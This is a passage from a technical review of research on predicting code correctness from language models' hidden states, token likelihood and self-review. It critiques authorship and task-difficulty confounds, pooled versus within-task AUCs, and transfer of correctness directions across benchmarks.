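Besides authorship, another possible explanation is the choice of tasks. The BigCodeBench tasks are ones that three strong models all failed, so the most natural reading of the task may often be wrong. A correct solution would then look unlikely no matter who wrote it. On HumanEval, where much weaker models wrote the wrong programs, likelihood is close to chance or somewhat above it. The problem seems to come from how the test was built, and doesn't show that likelihood is always misleading.

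Two further sets of fitting pairs help to separate these explanations. One comes from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and pairs its reference solutions with failed attempts by GPT-4, so it has the same authorship cue. The other is synthetic. Llama-3.2-11B wrote 20 tasks along with a correct and an incorrect solution for each, so both programs in a pair have the same author. Here is the selection accuracy for directions fitted on each set, in percent:

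| Test benchmark | Fitting pairs | Mistral | Qwen | Code Llama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | same benchmark | 51.1 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| BigCodeBench | MBPP+ | 47.8 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| BigCodeBench | synthetic | 33.0 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 30.5 |
| HumanEval | same benchmark | 49.3 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 44.0 |
| HumanEval | MBPP+ | 39.9 | 39.6 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| HumanEval | synthetic | 38.1 | 63.0 | 25.5 | 47.8 |

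On BigCodeBench, the synthetic directions do little better than guessing, and for Qwen they do much worse. This could be because authorship accounted for most of the original 50% to 56%. But each synthetic direction comes from only five tasks, so it may be a poor fit.

The HumanEval results are better evidence for a real signal, because the synthetic directions score 63% for Qwen and 48% for OpenCoder, and authorship can't have influenced how they were fitted. But Qwen seems unlikely to have a single clean representation of correctness, since the same directions score 63% on one benchmark and 12% on the other. The 2026 follow-up by Ribeiro and colleagues goes further by using pairs that differ only in a planted bug.

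### Ranking a model's own samples

A second experiment in the same paper removes the authorship cue from the test. Each model writes ten solutions to every test task, and each score is used to rank those ten. The same model wrote all ten, so a score can only do well by distinguishing good attempts from bad ones.

Ribeiro and Devanbu compare the top-ranked program with two simple alternatives. One is a random pick from the ten. The other is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves with a single attempt, for which they use a lower temperature (less randomness in choosing each token). They also train RankEF, an existing ranker based on the CodeT5+ model. It learns from programs for 5,000 practice tasks, together with a record of what happened when those programs ran. These are the HumanEval results, as the percentage of tasks for which the chosen program passes the tests:

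| Chosen program | Mistral | Qwen | Code Llama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (pass@1) | 34.7 | 85.1 | 41.3 | 78.5 |
| Random pick of ten | 38.0 | 64.5 | 35.5 | 76.9 |
| Highest token likelihood | 33.9 | 80.2 | 39.7 | 76.0 |
| Better kind of self-review | 33.9 | 26.4 | 31.4 | 64.5 |
| RankEF | 35.5 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 75.2 |
| Direction, HumanEval pairs | 41.3 | 85.1 | 35.5 | 63.6 |
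| Direction, synthetic pairs | 41.3 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 80.2 |

For Qwen, choosing programs by the direction instead of at random raises the share of correct picks from 64.5% to 85.1%. Neither authorship nor task difficulty can explain this gain. But token likelihood achieves most of that gain, reaching 80.2%, so it is useful again when all the programs have the same author. A single low-temperature attempt does exactly as well as generating ten programs and ranking them.

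The gains for the other models are smaller or absent. The direction from synthetic pairs scores 6.6 points higher than a single attempt for Mistral and 1.7 points higher for OpenCoder, but about 10 points lower for Code Llama. It outperforms RankEF for three of the four models. Few comparisons in the ranking experiment were statistically significant, and with 121 tasks, a 5-point gap is only six tasks.

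On BigCodeBench, the directions fitted on BigCodeBench pairs found the reference solution more than half the time in the four-way test. When they rank the models' own samples, they do slightly worse than a random pick for all four models. In total, across the four models, the top-ranked program passes on about 51 tasks, compared with 68 for random picks. The numbers are small because stronger models had failed these tasks, but the large advantage from the four-way test does not appear. This is probably the clearest evidence that much of that advantage came from how the options were assembled.

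The directions from synthetic pairs do a little better on BigCodeBench, where 2.7% to 8.4% of their top-ranked programs are correct, compared with 1.6% to 7.6% of random picks. They do better than RankEF for two models and worse for two. Even with the best of the three fittings, the top-ranked program is correct less often than a single attempt for Qwen (7.1% against 7.4%) and OpenCoder (8.4% against 11.4%).

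These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which gives average improvements over pass@1 of 21.3% on HumanEval and 51.1% on BigCodeBench. The averages can't refer to the top-ranked program alone, because the summary also lists a 32.5% improvement on BigCodeBench for random selection. That figure makes sense only if a task also counts as solved when a correct program appears further down a shortlist. The shortlists contain up to five of the ten programs, and someone still has to identify the correct one.

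However, shortlists are useful on their own. When the HumanEval direction picks five of Mistral's ten programs for each task, the shortlist includes a correct program for 64.5% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for RankEF. The maximum possible is 67.8%, the share of tasks for which any of the ten programs is correct. Fitting the direction takes about four seconds, while setting up RankEF took 162 hours of GPU time. RankEF is faster at scoring, taking 0.2 seconds per task compared with 0.4 for the direction.

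### How fair is the comparison with self-review?

The comparison gives the direction an advantage over self-review. The direction method uses labelled pairs from the same benchmark to choose a vector, its sign and a layer. In self-review, the model gets no examples and must answer without first working through the code.

The comparison is fairer when the direction uses no labels from the test benchmark. The MBPP+ directions meet this condition, and most of the lead disappears. On BigCodeBench, they beat the better kind of self-review by 19 points for Mistral but by only 1 or 2 points for Code Llama and OpenCoder, and they score 1 point below it for Qwen. On HumanEval, they score within about 4 points of the best alternative for every model, and slightly below it for two.

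The result also depends on the prompt. When Ribeiro and colleagues reran the 2025 recipe with more structured prompts, it scored 40% to 43% on BigCodeBench instead of 50% to 56%. Those scores are still well above self-review for three of the models, but about the same as Qwen's self-review score of 41%.

Self-review can also use labelled data. Gros and Devanbu, for example, use it to fit a two-parameter curve that converts raw confidence into better-calibrated probabilities, so that programs given a probability of 80% are correct closer to 80% of the time. But an increasing curve leaves the order of the programs unchanged, so it can't improve selection accuracy. To improve that, self-review would need examples in the prompt, further training or time to reason.

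The bare prompt makes a fault like the one in the odd-values function especially hard to catch. Noticing it requires tracing which positions the loop visits and comparing them with the task. A model that answers "True" or "False" immediately has to do this in a single pass through its layers. Newer self-review prompts let the model work through the code before answering. The prompt in *V_1* (2026) gives the model two solutions and instructs it to trace each one on test cases, including edge cases, and write out its reasoning before rating them from 1 to 10.

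### Larger models judging their own code

The four models in the 2025 comparison are small, and self-review might improve with size. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5), each on code it had written. The tasks were 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL database queries.

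They also tested a method based on agreement between samples. The model writes ten more programs for the same task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts all eleven into groups that it expects to behave identically. If P(C) is the share of programs in group C, functional entropy is −Σ P(C) log P(C). It is 0 if all eleven programs are in one group and about 0.59 if they split into groups of eight and three. Low entropy counts as confidence. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models:

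| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

Token likelihood performs above chance in all 15 combinations of model and language. That fits the authorship explanation, since here each model scores only its own programs, with no reference solutions in the comparison. The lowest token probability does better than the average in 11 of the 15, so a single low-probability token seems informative.

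Asking for the probability of "True" works fairly well for Python, much better than you would expect from the near-random choices of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. It's unreliable elsewhere, with an AUC of 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java. Stated confidence is usually worse. But these AUCs pool all the tasks, so they may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. That is especially likely for functional entropy, which has the same value for all eleven programs for a task and so can't be used to choose between them.

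### Models that reason before giving a verdict

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by showing a judge two programs for the same task, both written by the same model, only one of which passes all the tests. The judge can't run any code, and it sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Guessing would score 50%. The code-generation part has 2,103 pairs based on LiveCodeBench problems.

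Of the 26 judges, those without special training in reasoning mostly did poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 58% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 53%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger version of one of the models in Ribeiro and Devanbu's study, 59%. The prompt asked all of these models to write their own solution first and compare, so telling them to reason wasn't enough to make them accurate. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a similar result for older models. Even GPT-4, the best judge it tested, often misjudged code, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on Java tasks.

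Models trained to produce long chains of reasoning did much better. Qwen3-8B, about as large as the models in the 2025 comparison, was right on 71% of pairs. QwQ-32B reached 77%, Claude 4 Sonnet 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82%.

The pairs and the four-way test use different tasks, so any comparison with the direction is loose. Under the same normal-distribution assumption as before, a score that finds the correct program among four 50% to 56% of the time would get roughly 72% to 77% of pairs right. Small reasoning models are close to that range and the best ones exceed it, without the authorship cue that the direction may have used. The gap between internal scores and self-review therefore looks much smaller for models that reason. OpenAI's o4-mini had already outscored Bui and colleagues' probe on HumanEval by a wide margin, though not on DevEval. *CodeJudgeBench* tests only the models' verdicts,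 so it doesn't show whether a probe on a reasoning model's hidden states would do better than its verdict.

These judges still make many mistakes. On the hardest pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62% of the time and most others were near or below 50%. These scores are low partly because Jiang and colleagues assigned difficulty levels by how many of the top judges got each pair right. More worryingly, reversing the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%.

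Scoring programs one at a time, as Ribeiro and Devanbu's self-review does, puts even reasoning models at a disadvantage. When Jiang and colleagues asked models to rate each program from 1 to 5, about half the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B rated the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%, so it was usually right when its ratings differed. A projection of the model's internal state onto a direction almost never ties, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how much information the model has about the code.

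One test gives the judges five solutions per problem, which is the closest they come to ranking a model's own samples. A judge succeeds only if it picks a correct solution over every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42% of the time with its own solutions and 82% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44% and 73% on the same two sets, so Gemini's wrong solutions seem to be harder for judges in general to spot, not just for Gemini.

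Some evidence suggests that models reason more accurately about their own code. *ReMind* (2025) tested five models on reasoning about what HumanEval programs do when they run, and each was most accurate on programs it had written itself. DeepSeek-V3 got 85.5% on its own code and about 48% to 55% on code by other models. Letting a model rewrite another model's program before reasoning about it recovered part of the lost accuracy. In Ribeiro and Devanbu's four-way test, all the wrong programs came from other models and the correct one came from the benchmark, so the test may understate how well self-review works on a model's own code. But their ranking experiment did use the model's own samples, and self-review without reasoning still did worse than a random pick for all four models on HumanEval.

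## Telling a hard task from a faulty program

A probe can predict failure because the hidden states indicate that the model usually fails at this kind of task, or because they indicate that this particular program has a fault. A score that reflects only the difficulty of the task is of little use to a programmer with a faulty program, because a correct solution to the same task would have scored just as low.

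Many published AUCs for code mix the two, because they pool the programs from every task. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for an easy task, of which 90 pass, and 100 for a hard task, of which 10 pass. A score that depends only on the task gives a 1 to every program for the easy task and a 0 to every program for the hard one. With 100 passing and 100 failing programs in total, there are 10,000 pairs to compare:

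- In 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs, the passing program comes from the easy task and the failing one from the hard task, so the passing program scores higher.
- In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, it is the other way round.
- In the remaining 1,800 pairs, both programs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half.

The pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which would look like a strong result in a paper. Within either task, every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and the score can't help anyone choose between two programs for the same task.

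Even with many tasks, a pooled AUC is almost entirely a comparison between programs from different tasks. With ten programs for each of 100 tasks, at most 1% of the pairs of passing and failing programs come from the same task. A within-task AUC uses only those same-task pairs. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines an equivalent measure for answers to questions. It takes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and counts how often the correct answer has the higher confidence.

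*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scored answers to reasoning questions by how certain the model was of its tokens. For every model, the average score separated right from wrong answers better across different questions than among answers to the same question.

### Forecasts from the prompt alone

A pre-generation probe gives every program sampled from one prompt the same score, so its within-task AUC is 0.5 no matter how high its pooled AUC is. The same limit applies to the security probes in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations*.

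Di Cicco trained his probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 40.1% of the 444 LiveCodeBench tasks on the first attempt. The probe's average AUC on unseen tasks was 0.881.

One obvious worry is prompt length. A classifier that uses only the number of tokens in the prompt has an AUC of 0.657, and a probe could pick up length from the hidden states. Di Cicco used residualization to remove it, which works as follows:

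1. For each of the 2,560 dimensions of the hidden state, fit a straight line on the training tasks that predicts the value in that dimension from the prompt length n: value ≈ a + b·n.
2. Subtract the line's prediction from the actual value, for training and test tasks alike.
3. Train and test the probe on what remains.

If a = 1 and b = 0.01 in some dimension, the line predicts a value of 4 for a 300-token prompt. If the actual value is 4.5, the probe gets the difference, 0.5. After this step, the AUC was still 0.842.

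A linear correction for length can miss nonlinear effects. Di Cicco therefore also trained a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network on length alone. None scored above 0.657, so nonlinear effects of length are unlikely to explain much of the result.

However, residualization only removes features a researcher thinks of and can measure. A prompt also reveals the topic, the kind of algorithm the problem needs and the size of the inputs, all of which affect difficulty. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and Di Cicco used all three tiers but doesn't report how well the tier alone would predict success. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much the hidden states add to an ordinary difficulty rating.

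Part of the signal may also come from the limit on answer length. Di Cicco stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens, so a task could count as a failure because the answer was cut off. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran into this problem with grade-school maths questions. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's program could parse were correct.

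### Two editions and an abandoned repair study

An earlier edition of Di Cicco's paper reported an AUC of 0.931. The latest edition reports 0.881 and doesn't explain the change, but the labels are clearly different. Between the two editions, the share of first attempts that passed rose from 14.0% to 40.1%, and the share of failures that passed after one repair fell from 29.1% to 5.3%.

The share of tasks solved within two attempts has changed fairly little, from about 39% to 43%, so many tasks that used to count as a failure followed by a successful repair may now count as first-time passes. Di Cicco may have corrected the way he extracted or ran the first program, but this is only a guess. Either way, the two AUCs are for predicting different labels, and 0.881 is the one to use.

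The change also undid a second part of the project. When a first attempt failed, Di Cicco gave the model its code and the error output and told it to fix the problem, allowing up to four repairs. He wanted to know whether the shift in the hidden state from the original prompt to the repair prompt predicted whether the repair would work.

The earlier edition reported a direction that separated 108 successful first repairs from 138 failed ones. About half of the direction's length disappeared when Di Cicco removed the linear effects of prompt growth, the length of the failed code and the type of failure. In the latest data, only 20 of the 266 tasks with a failed first attempt recovered, 14 of them at the first repair. Fourteen examples are far too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions, so Di Cicco makes no claim about repair in the latest edition.

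### Difficulty for people and difficulty for a model

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained pre-generation probes for a wider range of models, on maths as well as code. For LiveCodeBench, they label a task 1 if at least one of the model's five programs passes. The label describes the task and the model together, so individual programs have no label.

They compared the probes with two classifiers that use only the text of the prompt. One uses its length, and the other uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by the words in it and gives more weight to rare ones. These are the AUCs for the three smaller models:

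| Model | Tasks solved | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Most of this performance can be achieved from the words in the problem alone. The hidden states add 5 or 6 points for the two Qwen models and nothing for the DeepSeek model. The probe reaches only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that solves over three quarters of the tasks. The probe's advantage over the problem text is often larger in maths. For single answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF.

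So a probe of this kind measures difficulty, but not necessarily what people find difficult. To compare difficulty for people with difficulty for the model, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from a maths competition for secondary-school students. Each problem has a human difficulty score, estimated from the results of large numbers of students. They trained one set of probes to predict this score and another to predict the share of attempts the model gets right. They evaluated the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

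The probes for human difficulty reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the probes for the model's own success rate reached 0.40 to 0.64. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more before answering, it solved more problems, but the success-rate probe's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation between predicted success and human difficulty also fell in strength, from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level of reasoning, the success-rate probe predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did.

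GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, including ones it reliably solves, so the length of its reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will fail.

Some of the drop in correlation may come from the labels, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five answers per problem. When a model gets most problems right all five times, those problems get the same label and can't be ranked by difficulty.

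Knowing the difficulty of a task is useful for deciding which model should attempt it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. For each problem, they chose the option with the highest value of

(predicted chance of success) − λ × (normalised cost),

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model has a cost of 0.1 and an expensive one has a cost of 1. On an easy problem with predicted chances of 0.80 and 0.92, the values are 0.78 and 0.72, so the cheap model gets the problem. On a hard one with chances of 0.30 and 0.85, the values are 0.28 and 0.65, and the expensive model gets it.

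On MATH, a set of competition problems, this rule matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it matched the best accuracy, 93.3%, for $1.15 instead of $1.75, a saving of about a third (the paper gives 37%). Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't report routing results for code. The TF-IDF figures suggest that a router using only the words in the prompt might do nearly as well there.

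### Programs that take shape over many steps

Ordinary language models write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in over many denoising steps, usually starting with the tokens it assigns the highest probability. A probe can therefore read the states for the whole answer at any stage, from when every position is masked to when the program is finished.

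Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, did this for two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Each model produced one answer per task in 128 steps, and Chiu and Liu trained separate probes at seven points along the way. The tasks included 257 MBPP problems, as well as grade-school maths (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and requests for structured data in the JSON format. This table shows the approximate range of AUCs across the two models:

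| Task | Before the first step | Best or last reading |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP code | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Science questions | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

For JSON, the AUC was already 0.78 to 0.80 before the first step and rose by only about 0.04.

The starting signal seems to reflect the difficulty of the prompt. Chiu and Liu tested this by training a probe on the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the diffusion models would succeed. On MBPP the probe had an AUC of 0.76, as good as probing the diffusion models themselves, even though Qwen2.5-7B took no part in writing the programs. Dream-7B started out as a version of Qwen2.5, which could explain some similarity, but LLaDA-8B has no such connection.

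Chiu and Liu also tried to use the early signal to choose between attempts. For each JSON task, they started five attempts with different random seeds, scored them after one step, and finished only the highest-scoring one. The improvement was 0.0% for both models, as you'd expect from a score that depends only on the task.

The reason for the later rise is less clear. The probes at later steps can use information about the code itself, and matching the passing and failing programs by length didn't lower the MBPP figures. A classifier that used only the length and format of the output reached just 0.67 to 0.68. But each task contributes only one program, so the comparison is still between tasks, and a half-written program may make it easier to see how hard the task is. Chiu and Liu didn't repeat the choice between seeds at a later step, or on code, which would have helped to separate these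 explanations.

They say ordinary language models lack the build-up of signal. But they probed the ordinary model only at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, so they didn't test whether its signal also grows as it writes.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared programs that diffusion models wrote for the same problem. They sampled several programs per problem and kept only problems with at least one pass and one failure. For each problem, they calculated how often a passing program scored above a failing one, then averaged over problems. In their original comparison of six diffusion models that write code, the best layer's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. So hidden states can contain information about a particular attempt, beyond the difficulty of the task.

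Follow-up experiments also removed task difficulty from the training data by subtracting the average hidden state of all attempts at the same problem from each program's hidden state. Suppose two attempts have the states (5.0, 1.2) and (5.0, 0.8). Subtracting their average, (5.0, 1.0), leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). This removes anything the attempts have in common, including features of the prompt that nobody measured, whereas residualization against prompt length removes only that one feature.

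The hidden states contained information about individual attempts, but they offered no clear advantage over the output probabilities that the model already provides. When both were tested on the same programs from DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had a within-task AUC of 0.842, and the best score based on output probabilities reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe's AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the program.

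These samples are small. The DiffuCoder comparison has 19 problems with five programs each. Each problem gives either four or six pairs of a passing and a failing program, so there are at most 114 pairs. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores they report, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is.

Comparing programs for the same task doesn't rule out every shortcut, because failing programs might be longer or might break off before the end. Miglani and colleagues therefore also tested DiffuCoder on programs that differ by a small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=". The AUC was 0.670 for edited MBPP programs and 0.692 for edited HumanEval programs. Both are well below 0.842, but a difference in overall style can't explain them.

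Attempts at the same task can start to differ early. Kirin used a probe to read a small model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, in answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. Across questions, the probe did no better than a baseline combining token probabilities with simple facts about the question, so difficulty could explain its success. But given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from only 73 pairs, and a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so some of the information is in the visible text.

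Several of the earlier results on code also pass a within-task test, though mostly by small margins. Bui and colleagues' probe chose working solutions slightly more often than random selection, and Ribeiro and Devanbu's direction had a large advantage only for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval.

The most impressive AUCs were not tested on ranking programs for the same task. Di Cicco's 0.881 and the 0.90 and 0.91 from Lugoloobi and colleagues come from pre-generation probes, which cannot do this. Chiu and Liu could have run such a test for their 0.84 to 0.87 on MBPP but did not. The main accuracy figures for OPENIA and AutoProbe, and the line-level AUCs from Gros and Devanbu, pool programs from many tasks.

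### An experiment that could separate the two

A better experiment would start with many programs for each task, all from the same model and prompt. The researchers would keep the tasks with both passing and failing programs and split them by task into training, validation and test sets. They would train the probe on how the model's internal states for each program differ from the task's average, and use the validation tasks to choose the layer. In testing, they would compare each program's score only with the scores of other programs for the same task. They would compute confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

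The probe would need to beat several alternatives on the same pairs: program length, token likelihood, the model's own judgement after reasoning, and a text classifier that reads both the task and the code. If it only matched the text classifier, the probe would still take little compute, but it would predict bugs no better than a classifier without access to the hidden states. A stronger test suite would also help, since a pair is meaningless if its "passing" program has an undetected bug.

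When a model makes only one attempt per task, researchers can instead compare tasks of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for nine benchmarks, including some for agents. With difficulty held constant, the models' stated confidence still had an average AUC of 0.74. The lead of the paper's own method, which estimates confidence from past experience, shrank from 0.08 to 0.05. Agents also allow comparisons within a single run, because the program changes during the run and Silva and colleagues label its condition as it does.

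Within-task tests can only use tasks for which a model wrote both passing and failing programs, which excludes many tasks. Miglani and colleagues sampled eight programs from Qwen2.5-Coder for each of 180 tasks, and only 56 tasks had both. For DiffuCoder, 19 of 120 tasks did. The excluded tasks include those that a model never solves, where a warning about a fault would be most useful. Testing a probe on those tasks requires a correct program from another source, such as the benchmark's reference solution, and the probe may then be detecting who wrote the code rather than whether it is correct.

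## Whether one direction in the model stands for correct code

A probe can separate passing programs from failing ones on one benchmark and still fail to do so on another. If a model's hidden states represent code correctness in general as a single direction, then a direction fitted on one set of programs should also rank programs from another set by correctness. Different reasonable methods of finding the direction should also give similar results, because each would produce a noisy estimate of the same vector.

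The claim that one direction stands for correct code applies to each model separately. AutoProbe's loss of accuracy when moved to a new model doesn't count against it, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

A weaker claim is that some direction separates correct from incorrect programs in each setting, but the direction varies between settings. A probe would then need labelled programs from every new setting. That would limit its use, since a probe would help most with code that has no tests to supply the labels.

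### Trying 576 configurations

Ribeiro and colleagues varied each choice in the method from the 2025 paper by Ribeiro, Spiess, Devanbu and Nadi. They kept the four models and the four-way test, in which guessing scores 25%.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Construction method | first principal component, mean difference |
| Hidden state | last token, average over the response tokens |
| Prompt for fitting | neutral, concept, function |
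| Prompt for testing | neutral, concept |
| Source of fitting pairs | other tasks from the test benchmark, MBPP+, synthetic tasks |
| Test benchmark | BigCodeBench, HumanEval |
| Model | Mistral, Qwen, Code Llama, OpenCoder |

The options combine to give 576 configurations. The neutral prompt contains only the task and the code. The concept prompt adds an instruction to consider the amount of correctness in the code. The function prompt contains an instruction to write a correct implementation if the program is correct, or an incorrect one if it is incorrect. Because that instruction reveals the label, Ribeiro and colleagues used the function prompt only for fitting.

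On BigCodeBench, the 2025 recipe selects the correct program for 40% to 43% of tasks. The best of the 24 recipes, which is the same for all four models, does so for 71% to 77%. It takes the mean difference, averages over the response tokens and uses the neutral prompt throughout.

That evidence for a common notion of correctness weakens when the fitting data changes. With pairs from MBPP+, the same method scores 36% for Mistral and 41% for Code Llama and OpenCoder. With synthetic pairs, it scores between 16% and 28% across the four models, no better than guessing.

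On HumanEval, the best recipe differs by model. Mistral does best with the function prompt and the last token (64.7%), Qwen with the concept prompt and the last token (79.4%), and OpenCoder with the function prompt and the average (66.8%). These recipes only narrowly beat the mean difference at the last token with the neutral prompt, which scores 64.6%, 74.5% and 65.4% for the same models, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 points across the ten splits.

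This last-token recipe also transfers well between sets of short exercises. The table gives selection accuracy in percent for two of the models, using the mean difference and the neutral prompt in every row:

| Hidden state | Tested on | Model | Pairs from same benchmark | MBPP+ pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | BigCodeBench | Mistral | 73.5 | 36.3 | 24.6 |
| Average | BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 74.8 | 41.1 | 28.4 |
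| Average | HumanEval | Mistral | 49.8 | 32.3 | 35.1 |
| Average | HumanEval | OpenCoder | 63.7 | 47.0 | 29.0 |
| Last token | HumanEval | Mistral | 64.6 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| Last token | HumanEval | OpenCoder | 65.4 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

For OpenCoder, pairs from other sources work slightly better than HumanEval's own, as do MBPP+ pairs for Qwen (79.1% against 74.5%). Synthetic pairs give 60% to 71% across all four models. Choosing one recipe after seeing the results of all 24 makes its scores look a little better than they should, but they are far above 25%, and who wrote the programs can't have affected a direction fitted on synthetic pairs. This is probably the study's best evidence that a direction means something beyond the data it was fitted on.

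The direction that carries over between short exercises is of little or no use on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries. The same last-token method scores 19% to 23% there with MBPP+ pairs and 23% to 32% with synthetic pairs.

Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. On BigCodeBench, a mean-difference direction fitted at the last token with the concept prompt scores 63% to 69% when the test prompt also uses the concept wording. It scores 37% to 55% when the test prompt is neutral, with the same model, fitting pairs and test programs.

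### What the variance analysis measures

Ribeiro and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which choices matter most. This method divides the variation in a set of results into shares that add up to 100%. A single choice has a larger share the more that changing it raises or lowers accuracy on average, and a combination of choices has a larger share the more the effect of one depends on the other. They began with the 192 configurations whose fitting pairs come from the test benchmark.

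For example, suppose that reading the last token gives 50% on BigCodeBench and 70% on HumanEval, while averaging over tokens gives 70% on BigCodeBench and 50% on HumanEval. The mean is 60% for each method and for each benchmark, so neither the method nor the benchmark has an effect by itself, and all of the variation comes from how they are combined.

The real results are similar. With the mean difference and the neutral prompt, averaging scores higher than the last token on BigCodeBench (71% to 77%, against 48% to 54%) but lower on HumanEval (50% to 64%, against 65% to 75%). Over all 192 configurations, the choice of hidden state and the benchmark each explain less than 1% of the variance, but their combination explains 12%.

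The combination of fitting and testing prompts explains the largest share of the variation (15%), followed by the model (14%). The terms that involve the benchmark add up to 47%. Since the benchmark alone explains almost nothing, nearly half of the variation comes from choices whose effects differ between the two benchmarks.

Completely random accuracies would give about 50%, close to that 47%. This is because 96 of the 191 independent comparisons among the 192 accuracies involve the choice between the two benchmarks, and the analysis has no separate share for noise. The 12% for hidden state and benchmark is much stronger evidence, because it comes from a single comparison, which would get about 0.5% by chance.

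The mean difference generally outperforms the principal component on both benchmarks, and construction method is the only choice whose better option is the same on both. The mean difference also keeps any shortcut that the test programs share, so its better results don't show that it is a purer measure of correctness.

When the analysis includes the fitting source, that source accounts for 75% of the variance on BigCodeBench. On HumanEval it accounts for 18%, while the construction choices account for 42% and the model for 40%. Averaged over all recipes and models, accuracy on BigCodeBench falls from 52% with the benchmark's own pairs to 35% with MBPP+ and 22% with synthetic pairs. On HumanEval it falls from 50% with the benchmark's own pairs to 43% with MBPP+ and 42% with synthetic pairs.

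### Pairs that differ only in the bug

A reference solution and a language model's failed attempt usually differ in many ways besides the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues expected that removing the other differences would give a better direction, so they made failing programs from the reference solutions.

They used mutation, a technique from software testing that makes a small change to a working program. Their generator has 20 operators, which do things like replace a comparison, change a constant, delete a statement or make a function return None. For example, HumanEval's solution to the exercise on odd values at even positions adds up every value x, at position idx, that meets a condition. An operator that replaces comparisons can change the condition like this:

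```python
idx % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1   # reference solution
idx % 2 != 0 and x % 2 == 1   # mutant
```

The expression idx % 2 is the remainder when idx is divided by 2, so it is 0 at even positions. The mutant adds up odd values at odd positions. This is the same mistake as in the model-written loop described earlier, but nothing else in the program has changed.

The generator infers variable types before it makes an edit, which rules out changes such as subtracting one string from another, since these would crash at once and wouldn't resemble a plausible bug. Ribeiro and colleagues then ran every mutant and kept only those that failed the benchmark's tests, leaving 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

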